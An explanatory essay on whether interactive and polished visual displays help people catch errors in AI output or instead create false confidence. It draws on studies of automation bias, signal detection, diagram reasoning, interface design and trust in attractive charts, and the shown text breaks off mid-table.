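# Do interactive visual interfaces help people catch AI errors, or do they create false confidence?

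## What it means to catch an AI error, and how false confidence is measured

People who use AI systems at work have to decide whether to accept the output. Often they read a block of text, but increasingly they look at something they can operate, such as a chart with filters or a diagram that unfolds step by step. An interactive visual interface is a display of an AI output, or of the grounds for it, that the user can explore by clicking, filtering, stepping or querying. A static display shows the same or similar content, but the user can't operate it. Whether interactive displays help people notice a machine's mistakes is an old question in aviation, medicine and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The question has a new aspect now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can build the display as well as the answer.

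In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates to check an AI's solutions to grade-school word problems. One problem asks for the floor area of a bathroom that is ten six-inch tiles wide and twenty long. One version of the interface shows the solution as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as arrows. Students can step forwards and backwards through the reasoning, mark the solution "correct" or "incorrect", and name the faulty step. The right answer is 50 square feet. A solution that took each tile to be a foot wide would give 200, and the graph would present it as neatly as a correct solution, so students have to check the reasoning themselves to tell whether it is right.

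A display like this combines visual form, interactivity and polish, which people tend to treat as one property. Visual form is how the content is laid out, such as in a paragraph, table or graph. Interactivity is whether there is anything for the user to operate. Polish is the finish, such as typefaces, colour schemes and smooth animation, that makes a page look professional but has no bearing on whether its content is true. Zhou and colleagues' graph version differed from plain text in its diagram, playback buttons, problem summary and colours, so nobody can attribute a difference between the groups to interactivity alone. The colours also do more than add polish, because each variable keeps its colour wherever it appears, which helps a student trace a number back to the question.

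An interface's polish can also vary independently of its accuracy. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model answers a prompt by writing an interactive web page. The researchers could change the pages' look by rewriting a short passage on style in the model's instructions. That passage specifies colours and fonts but does nothing to check the facts. Users may take a polished look as a sign of accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fluent, confident prose of language models already leads people to mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

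### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is substituting a machine's advice for one's own search and judgment. It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka documented in *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 medical students near the end of their degrees. The students entered prescriptions for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. Students let through 49.1% of the unsafe medicines with no alerts, 8.3% when the alerts worked, and 77.8% when the alert system failed to flag the unsafe medicine. When the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine,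 students withheld it in 64.3% of cases, against 7.4% without alerts. The alerts were faulty in half of the scenarios that had them, which is a high failure rate. But the experimenters had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the students could open a reliable drug reference from the same screens.

People can easily make both errors when reading a display of AI output. If a dashboard marks doubtful figures in red, users may miss errors in the unmarked figures (omission). They may also follow a wrong recommendation because it is stated confidently at the top of the page (commission).

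Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behavior from trust, which they treat as a feeling. A person can distrust a system and still accept its answer because they are short of time. Simple agreement with the AI is an imperfect measure of overreliance because it also counts people who would have reached the same answer alone. Some studies therefore record people's answers before showing them the AI's, then measure how often they switch to it or how far they move towards it.

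### Catches, false alarms and suspicion

A reviewer needs to reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, and an interface can make people better at one while making them worse at the other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying this kind of checking with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that treats these two abilities separately.

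Suppose a reviewer sees 100 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Working from plain text, the reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones. The hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer correctly rejects, is 60%. The false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, is 10%. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells wrong from right:

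d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.5. A reviewer who rejected outputs at random would reject correct and incorrect ones at the same rate, so d′ would be zero.

One way to picture this is to imagine that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. The right outputs form one bell curve of impressions and the wrong outputs form another, further along, and the curves overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks. The reviewer also has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever falls beyond it. The position of that line reflects response bias, a general tendency to accept or to reject, whatever the output's quality. Its usual measure is the criterion, c:

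c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Scored this way, a positive c means reluctance to reject. The sign flips in studies that count accepting AI advice as the positive response, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), so it helps to check which convention a study uses.

Now give the same reviewer one of three interfaces.

| Display | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Verdicts correct |
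|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 84% |
| Interface A | 16 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 88% |
| Interface B | 16 | 20 | 1.5 | −0.08 | 76% |
| Interface C | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 84% |

Interface A does what its designers hoped. The reviewer catches four more errors and throws out no additional good work. (The criterion falls a little anyway, because c counts from the midpoint between the curves, and Interface A has pushed the curves apart.)

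Interface B also yields 16 catches, and it would look equally successful in a study that reported only overreliance, because accepted errors fall from eight to four. But the reviewer now rejects 20 good outputs instead of 8. Sensitivity has not improved; Interface B has only made the reviewer more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with language models, rather than people, as the reviewers. When each answer came with a longer account of the work, the models still caught nearly every error, but one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

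Interface B may still be useful. Reviewers using it miss four fewer errors than those reading plain text but raise twelve more false alarms, so it is better than plain text whenever a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true in a cancer clinic. But a supervisor could get much the same result without a new interface by telling reviewers of the plain text to be stricter.

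### Confidence without correctness

Interface C leaves every verdict as it was. The reviewer misses the same eight errors as before, but feels surer about them.

Measuring false confidence requires asking the reviewer how certain they are of each verdict. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a person is well calibrated, about 95% of the verdicts they give with 95% certainty are correct. Suppose that with plain text, the reviewer gives 60 verdicts with 95% certainty and 57 of them are correct, which is a perfect match. The reviewer also misses eight errors, but has doubts about those verdicts. With Interface C, the reviewer misses the same eight errors and is 95% certain of those verdicts too. Now only 57 of the 68 verdicts given with 95% certainty are correct, or 84%. This is false confidence, a rise in certainty with no matching rise in correctness.

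False confidence does practical harm because doubt prompts people to ask a colleague, open the source document or return to the question later. With plain text, people might have checked the eight errors again. Interface C removes that chance, although every figure in the table stays the same.

Higher confidence can be justified. A reviewer using Interface A is right more often, so they have reason to feel somewhat surer. A study therefore has to measure both confidence and correctness on the same items, and preferably report confidence separately for the errors people missed.

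### Why trust, satisfaction and speed cannot settle it

Much of the research on AI interfaces measures trust, which is easier to measure than whether people catch errors. But a trust rating for the whole system averages over its good and bad outputs. Trust might rise with Interface A, where the increase is justified, and with Interface C, where it is not, and the questionnaire would show the same rise for both.

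Preference has the same weakness. Leviathan and colleagues found that raters preferred the AI-built web pages to a chatbot's usual formatted text 82.8% of the time, and to unformatted text 97% of the time. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of up to 72% in human preference over ordinary chat. These results are strong evidence of what people like, but a rater could prefer one of the Google pages, a scrolling timeline of the history of clocks, without finding out whether its dates were right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisors, concludes that neither satisfaction nor self-reported confidence is a sufficient stand-in for appropriate reliance. It cites an experiment on AI-assisted search in which people enjoyed the AI tool more even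 when they made less accurate decisions with it.

Speed is even harder to interpret, because people go faster both when a display makes checking easy and when they stop checking. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who got tools for exploring the evidence and no recommendation took 48.5. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the two groups, but the recommendation, unlike the exploration tools, lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before they said a theme was present.

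### Why the share of wrong items matters

Accuracy, the obvious alternative, is also flawed because it depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. In the worked example, someone who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would score 80%, which is higher than the reviewer's score with Interface B. If 90% of the outputs were wrong and the reviewer's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, Interface B would score about 80% and plain text 63%, though the reviewer would be no better at telling right from wrong. Interface B scores higher than plain text only when more than about 43% of the outputs are wrong.

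In the mathematics study, each student saw ten solutions, nine of them wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, above the average of every group in the experiment. Students also had to name the faulty step, which guards somewhat against blind rejection, because a student who was merely suspicious would often name the wrong one. But this requirement doesn't show how many correct solutions a display leads people to reject. With one correct solution per student, a student's false alarm rate can only be 0% or 100%, and at either value the formula for d′ gives infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard correction, which is to add half to each count before dividing by the number of items plus one. For a single item that gives 25% or 75%, which is too coarse to be a useful measure of a student's false alarm rate.

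The share of wrong items also changes how people behave. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, that was either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there" (a standardized difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the most extreme effects. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI output seldom get that feedback.

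*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a 2021 experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The rates of misses and false alarms both varied widely with the share of cancerous cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When 90% were cancerous, they called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous. Taking a majority vote of seven people raised both error rates, because a vote amplifies mistakes that most people make.

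Some of this shift is reasonable. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and 20 outputs in 100 are wrong, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence favours "wrong" by at least four to one. If 2 in 100 are wrong, the threshold rises to 49 to one. But where missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct output, a reviewer who has drifted into accepting nearly everything is accepting too readily. None of these experiments had people review AI output, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain. Its direction is still a reason for caution about any study that plants errors in half or more of its items, since people checking a good AI system will see errors much less often.

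There are two competing views of what interactive displays do. In the first, they work like Interface A, letting people inspect an output's structure and evidence and find errors they would have missed in plain text. In the second, they work mostly like Interface C, where a polished page and the feeling of having explored it make people more confident in what they accept but no better at telling whether it is right.

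## The case that interactive displays help people find errors

To check an AI's answer written in prose, a reviewer has to find the facts that each step depends on, which may be several paragraphs back, and then judge whether the step follows from them. Advocates of interactive displays hold that a well-made display saves the reviewer most of the searching, which leaves more attention for judging the steps. On this view, people miss errors largely because checking is laborious, so a display that makes checking easier should help them catch more errors without also rejecting more good work.

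### Looking instead of searching

The theory behind this position predates language models by decades. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) asked why a drawing can make a problem easier even when it adds no information to the text. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in one from the other. The two are computationally equivalent only if the reader could also draw the same conclusions from both with the same speed and ease. A paragraph and a diagram are often informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

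One of their examples is a pulley problem. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the other end of the rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, down and under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. If nothing moves, how heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

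If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 at both ends. Both of its strands pull down on pulley A, so the second rope, which holds pulley A, carries a force of 2. Two strands of the second rope pull up on pulley C, so pulley C lifts the second weight with a force of 4. The first rope adds 1, so the second weight must be 5.

Everyone Larkin and Simon watched work on this problem drew it. To explain why, Larkin and Simon compared two versions of a simple model of a problem solver. Both apply the same physics rules in the same seven steps. One works from a list of sentences, which it has to scan for each fact it needs, and it examines 138 items in all. The other works from a diagram and finds nearly every fact next to where it has just been working, so it hardly has to search.

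The same difference could help someone check a solution. Suppose an AI forgets that the first rope also holds up the second weight, and answers 4. Every step it took is right, so a reviewer who follows the prose may find no false sentence. To spot the omission, they have to go back to the problem and check whether anything else supports that weight. This step took the sentence-reading model the most work, as it had to examine 31 items. A drawing of the problem shows both ropes meeting the weight.

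Diagrams can also show facts that the text never mentions. A sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines implies eight angles without naming any of them, but anyone who draws the three lines can see them all. A peak or a sudden jump is much easier to spot in a graph than in a table of the same numbers.

These results come from a model. Larkin and Simon did not time people or ask them to check anyone's work, and the figure of 138 assumes that a reader scans the sentences in order. They also say that a diagram helps only if its maker has grouped the facts that the reader will need at the same time, and only if the reader knows how to use it. Physics students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from a force diagram will find it largely useless. This is a reason to expect experts to gain more than novices from displays that follow the conventions of their field.

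### Making a fault visible

Larkin and Simon explain why the layout of information matters. Ecological interface design is a theory of what information a display should contain. It grew out of research on the control rooms of power plants and similar systems, where operators cannot see the process they control and the traditional panel gives each sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, use an imaginary shoe-tying machine to illustrate the problem with such panels. The user types commands to two robotic arms and watches 15 meters, which show the position of each lace, each arm and the shoe in three dimensions. Even with all these readings, the user would struggle to notice that a lace had broken.

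In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) describe a fault as a break in one or more of a system's constraints. These are the relationships that hold between variables in a working system because of the laws of physics and the way engineers built it. An operator can see the break only if the display includes every variable in the relationship. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display should cover all the constraints that matter to the system's goals.

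Designers find those constraints by describing the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Rasmussen called this description the abstraction hierarchy, and for industrial processes it has five levels. A water tank that supplies a building is a simple example.

| Level | What it describes | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying the building with 6 litres a minute |
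| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Water in, minus water out, equals the change in the amount stored |
| Generalized function | The basic jobs the system has to do | Pumping, storing and releasing water |
| Physical function | The components and how they connect | The pump's speed, the valves' settings and the pipes between them |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The position of the pump, pipes and tank in the basement |

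Means-ends links connect the levels. An operator can follow a link up to see why something is there, or down to see how the system does it. The pump, for instance, is there to move water, and the system moves water to keep the building supplied.

Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into the tank and 6 flow out, but the tank gains only 1 litre a minute instead of 4. The building still gets its water, and all three readings look normal on separate dials. A display that draws the expected rise beside the actual rise clearly shows that 3 litres a minute are missing. The operator can then follow the links down from the broken water balance to the parts that hold or carry water, and ignore everything else. The cause may be a leak or a faulty meter.

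The argument for an interactive display over a good static picture is also strongest here, because a power plant, like a long AI report, has too many parts to show in full detail on one screen. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess players, programmers and professional troubleshooters, who tended to start with the overall function of a problem and work down to the details. Someone repairing a television might first establish that the power supply has failed, then look only at the components connected to it. A display that lets a reviewer open a summary figure to see the numbers behind it supports the same way of working.

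During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had to rely on a rule of thumb. They judged the amount of water in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This normally worked, but during the accident steam formed in the system, and the level no longer showed how much water there was. The operators kept using it and concluded that there was plenty of water, when the pressurizer was mainly full of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have let them see directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point.

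An early experiment summarized in the same paper gives the theory some support. Experts and novices watched a simulated plant with two reservoirs for 25 to 30 seconds, then had to identify its state. They had no training in diagnosing its faults and got no feedback. One display showed only the component settings and the variables the plant was meant to control, while the other added quantities from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Diagnosis was better with the fuller display, mainly among the experts. Because that display contained more information, the result supports showing the right variables but is weak evidence about visual form. Researchers have since tested an ecological display with a computer's advice in simulated air traffic control, which is closer to reviewing AI output.

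A display that people take in at a glance may be good for catching large errors but poor for catching small ones. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Those who calculated got the exact answer more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely.

An incomplete display is a bigger danger. In one set of experiments that Vicente and Rasmussen review, people used a diagram that left out some causes of failure to estimate how likely various failures were. Both technical experts and novices tended to neglect the missing causes. In another study, people given a deliberately incomplete decision diagram did worse than people given no diagram. A designer therefore has to know the constraints of the task well, and an AI that builds its own display may not.

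Much AI output has constraints that a display could use. The lines of a budget have to add up to its total, and a nurse cannot work on two wards at once. In the bathroom problem, ten six-inch tiles span five feet, so a floor plan with a scale in feet could show that the answer of 200 square feet is wrong. Legal arguments and literary essays have fewer such constraints, so ecological design is less useful for them.

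### A direct test with wrong solutions

The mathematics experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the strongest direct evidence that interactive displays help people find errors in AI reasoning. The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four whose answer times were unusually short or long. They randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. In the plain-text format, students read the problem, a solution in paragraphs and the final answer.

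The three interactive formats presented the same solutions in different ways, as Zhou and colleagues show with the bathroom problem. Interactive text divides the solution into blocks, so that one block turns 10 tiles of 6 inches into 60 inches and the next converts that to 5 feet. Interactive code writes each step as a line of simplified code, and a panel shows each variable's value as the student runs it. In the interactive graph, an arrow marked "÷12" joins 60 inches to 5 feet. All three formats put the problem and a short summary of its numbers on the left and the solution on the right, with matching colours and buttons for moving through the steps.

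| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive group gave significantly more correct verdicts than the plain-text group and was significantly better at locating the faulty step. The evidence is strongest for the graph (p = 0.003 for verdicts) and weakest for interactive text (p = 0.047). The verdicts of the three interactive groups did not differ significantly from one another. Students with interactive formats were a little faster on average, though no pairwise comparison of times was significant, so their higher accuracy does not seem to have come from taking more time.

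The students who used interactive text found more errors than those who used plain text, even though both groups gave their own format low ratings for helping them understand solutions and find errors. This is some evidence against the idea that a display helps only by making people feel capable.

### What could explain the improvement

Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so an interactive format might have raised scores simply by making students more suspicious. The reported averages allow a partial check. They imply that the plain-text students caught about 71% of the errors if they all accepted their one correct solution, and about 82% if they all rejected it. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for the graph group, so that group caught more errors however students judged the correct solutions. The ranges for the other two interactive formats overlap with the range for plain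 text.

A group could catch more errors simply by being more suspicious of every solution. Zhou and colleagues chart the verdicts on correct solutions separately, but each group gave only about 31 of them, so its estimated false alarm rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. They explain that a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they feared would tire the students. They could instead have used fewer kinds of error and more correct solutions.

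The step-location results answer this worry better. Solutions had between four and seven steps, so a student who rejected one blindly and guessed at the faulty step would be right at most a quarter of the time. Even on the assumptions that most favour suspicion as the explanation, the graph group rejected about 25 percentage points more of the wrong solutions than the plain-text group. Blind guessing on those extra rejections would raise correct step location by about 6 points, but the actual rise was 19 points. Students with a hunch could do better than blind guessing, and a format that separates the steps may make it easier to report which one is wrong. But the whole difference is hard to explain unless students with the graph also understood the solutions better.

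It is less clear which part of the display helped them. Interactive text had the same layout, summary, colours and step controls as the graph, but no diagram. On verdicts, it beat plain text by 7 points, while the graph beat plain text by 12. The 5-point difference between the graph and interactive text might be due to the diagram, but it was not statistically significant. A plain page with the same summary and colours but no buttons might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

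The way the researchers prepared the solutions also limits how far the result applies to ordinary use. The errors came from an existing collection in which other researchers had planted and labelled nine kinds of mistake, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, converted each solution into a structured outline with a tag marking the wrong step. A language model then built the display from that outline, so its wording or emphasis could have given away the error. A coloured graph offers more ways for this to happen than a paragraph does. Zhou and colleagues used fixed templates to keep the displays consistent, which reduces the risk but does not rule it out.

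The labels also gave the display builder an advantage that it would not normally have. When an AI misreads a problem on its own, no label marks the mistake, so the summary may repeat it. If the AI takes each tile to be a foot wide, for example, it may write "10 tiles × 1 foot" in both the summary and the solution. The summary in the experiment was meant to give students the problem's key numbers to check the solution against, but in this case the two would agree. It is therefore unclear how much the format would help with an AI's own unlabelled mistakes.

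Another problem is that the paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall comparison of the four groups on verdicts, step location and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The one for time looks especially doubtful, since the groups' average times differed by at most 7 seconds while individual students' times varied by around 40. The main finding rests on the separate comparisons of each format with plain text, which have their own figures. Still, someone should recompute the results from the raw data before a school or company relies on them.

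The difference between formats was not significant for any single kind of error, which is unsurprising because each student saw only one example of each kind. Zhou and colleagues infer from the general pattern that the benefit extends across kinds of error, but they have too little data to show that. The students were also checking arithmetic they could have done themselves, so they were more like experts reviewing routine work in their own field than people facing a problem they could not solve alone. The experiment makes a good case that a structured, interactive presentation can help people find planted errors in work they could have done themselves, but the size of the benefit in real work is uncertain.

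### Noticing what the AI has assumed

An AI can make a mistake by reasoning soundly from an assumption that doesn't fit the user's situation, and the user may be the only one who can notice. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system built for this problem. Hippo turns the long reasoning a language model writes before answering into a tree of topics, where users can edit, delete or add branches. When the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as their budget for a trip, Hippo pauses and prompts the user for it.

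Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version of the same reasoning, which they could also edit. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for awareness of the AI's assumptions was 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with text, and for making sense of the reasoning it was 6.44 and 5.19. One participant said of the text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another skimmed the text in under a minute but paid more attention to Hippo's tree.

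These comments fit the theory that a good display saves people from searching. They also suggest that the pauses mattered, because participants rarely edited the tree unless Hippo prompted them with a question. However, the dilemmas had no right answers, and Pang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught an error. They report that users could quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output, but they base this on what participants said and did in a small study without planted mistakes.

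Participants also felt more confident about their decisions with Hippo (6.06 against 5.06), but the study could not show whether that confidence was justified. Their caution when reading the AI's final answer did not change significantly. Seven people said they became more cautious and seven said they became less cautious. One person in the less cautious group explained that after spending more time on the reasoning, they trusted the final answer to reflect their feedback.

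## The case that polished and interactive displays create false confidence

The Hippo user who trusted the final answer more after working on the reasoning may have had good reason to, but critics of interactive displays think people often mistake time spent with a display for evidence that its content is true. On this view, people seldom check an output fact by fact, and instead judge it by how professional it looks, how easy it is to follow and whether they helped shape it. Good design improves all of these for a wrong answer as much as for a right one, which creates false confidence, as with Interface C in the worked example.

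Language models make the worry more pressing. When people had to build charts by hand, a polished chart was at least weak evidence that someone had spent time working on the numbers. A model can now make any answer look just as polished within minutes.

### Taking a realistic or attractive display for an accurate one

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) report that they repeatedly found the same pattern while testing displays for the US Navy: users preferred realistic displays and expected to perform better with them, but performed worse. They call the cause naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to get information from realistic displays. Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people assume that a lifelike picture will give them everything they need. But the brain samples little of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, some of which are wrong.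 For example, people increasingly underestimate distances towards the back of a three-dimensional view.

Navy displays traditionally mark ships and aircraft with flat, abstract symbols. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, users identified these symbols better than small three-dimensional models, although they were enthusiastic about the models and had predicted that they would help. The models were harder to tell apart because real aircraft look alike, whereas the symbols were designed to be distinct. The models were also ambiguous, because a plane that seemed to point southeast might be flying level in that direction, or heading east and descending. A follow-up, also called *Naïve Realism* (2011), reports that many later evaluations also found that added realism often impairs performance even though it appeals to users.

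People monitoring a busy display missed many changes and overrated their ability to spot them. CHEX, a tool that listed the important changes in a plain table, cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses. Smallman and St. John then compared CHEX with an interactive instant replay tool that let people rerun recent events at high speed. Many participants and colleagues expected replay to be useful, but people who had it did worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones.

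Someone reviewing an AI's finished work would not face that drawback, since nothing new happens during the replay. The finding that people were bad at predicting which tool would help them still applies. The table that did help was also a display, so the result is a reason to be wary of lifelike displays, but not to go back to prose.

*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) tested a display that, unlike these, gave advice. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in terrain drawn at two levels of realism. The display pointed out some of the targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped people find targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, which is how omission errors happen. People also relied more on the cues when the terrain was more realistic,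 which seems to match the critics' prediction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the extra reliance appeared when the cues were reliable, and relying on them was then sensible. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, report a related experiment in which half of the 16 participants steered through the terrain while the other half watched a route someone else had steered. Neither steering nor a more realistic scene directly affected trust in the display. In the doctoral thesis *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in a detailed scene. People may have relied on the cue because they couldn't make out the target, without trusting the cue any more than before.

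Studies of ordinary graphs provide better evidence about how appearance affects trust. In *Fooled by beautiful data*, Lin and Thornton (2021) asked people how beautiful they found graphs from scientific publications, news reports and social media, and how much they trusted them. *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, from Notes on Persuasion, puts the total at 859 graphs. People trusted beautiful graphs more, whatever the source. That could be reasonable if careful people also make better-looking graphs, so a fourth study varied beauty and misleadingness separately. Beauty affected trust, but misleadingness did not. If people treat AI-made charts the same way, they will trust a misleading chart more when a model improves its styling, and the distortion won't lower their trust.

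Polish probably doesn't increase everyone's trust, or every kind of trust. *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that people's trust in a chart's design fell and rose as the chart became more complex, while their trust in its data stayed stable. *Visualizing Trust* (2025) warns that design choices which suit children's education may backfire in a financial report. Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data* describes research at MIT in which some viewers suspected that very beautiful charts were meant to sell them something, and thought charts with default settings were honest but amateurish.

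### Taking ease for understanding

A display can also mislead people about how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the way 48 items such as zippers and can openers work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants' ratings fell after they had to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

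Interactive displays may strengthen the illusion because they give people something to operate. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people can confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks how it works wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a student who has stepped forwards and backwards through the graph of the bathroom problem knows how to operate it and can say what every arrow does. The student may mistake this for understanding the problem and never ask whether the tiles are really a foot wide.

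*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake, in which people who understand what they can observe of a phenomenon assume they also understand its underlying mechanism. AI may add to this problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that illusions of deep understanding will increase as access becomes easier.

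Nobody in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments was checking a machine's work, so this argument relies on analogy. In the mathematics experiment, students who stepped through a graph found more errors than those who read plain text, which seems to count against the argument. But every student had to name the faulty step. This is similar to having to explain how a zipper works, and it may have dispelled any illusion the graph created. People who use a dashboard at work seldom have to do anything similar.

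### Accepting an answer because one can adjust it

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied another effect of giving people something to do. They asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts. In earlier experiments, they had found that people tend to abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than human forecasters do.

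In the first of three studies, people were considerably more likely to choose a statistical model over their own judgment when they could modify its forecasts. The 288 participants estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and in a third they could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

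The second study varied how much people could adjust the forecasts, and the amount hardly mattered. If people had wanted control mainly to correct the model, they should have valued having more room to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome and don't much mind how little. In the third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was the better forecaster and more likely to use it again.

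A manager who can use a dashboard slider to adjust an AI's sales forecast up or down by 5% may feel more comfortable accepting it, even though the forecast could be off by 50%. The slider gives the manager no information about whether the forecast is right.

But the extra acceptance helped participants in these experiments. They had tended to rely on the model too little, and those who could modify it used it more and made better forecasts. The same effect would do harm where the model performs worse than its user, or where the user's job is to catch occasional large mistakes. It is also unclear whether filters and tabs, which change the view but not the answer, give people any feeling of control over the outcome. In Yeh and Wickens' experiment, participants who steered through the terrain trusted the display no more than those who watched, so operating a display may not be enough to increase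 trust.

### Specialists who misread their own charts

Training should protect people from some of these mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this on data scientists, using charts from their own field. They gave 11 data scientists one of two widely used interpretability tools, which draw charts of how a machine learning model uses each piece of information it has. The participants also received 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built several common faults into the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as someone might do to fill in missing values. This created a spike in the model's predictions at 38 that had nothing to do with what 38-year-olds earn.

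| Fault | How it appeared in the data | Data scientists who identified it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in with an average | A tenth of high earners had the age 38 | 4 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 |
| The same information twice | Two separate variables for education | 3 |
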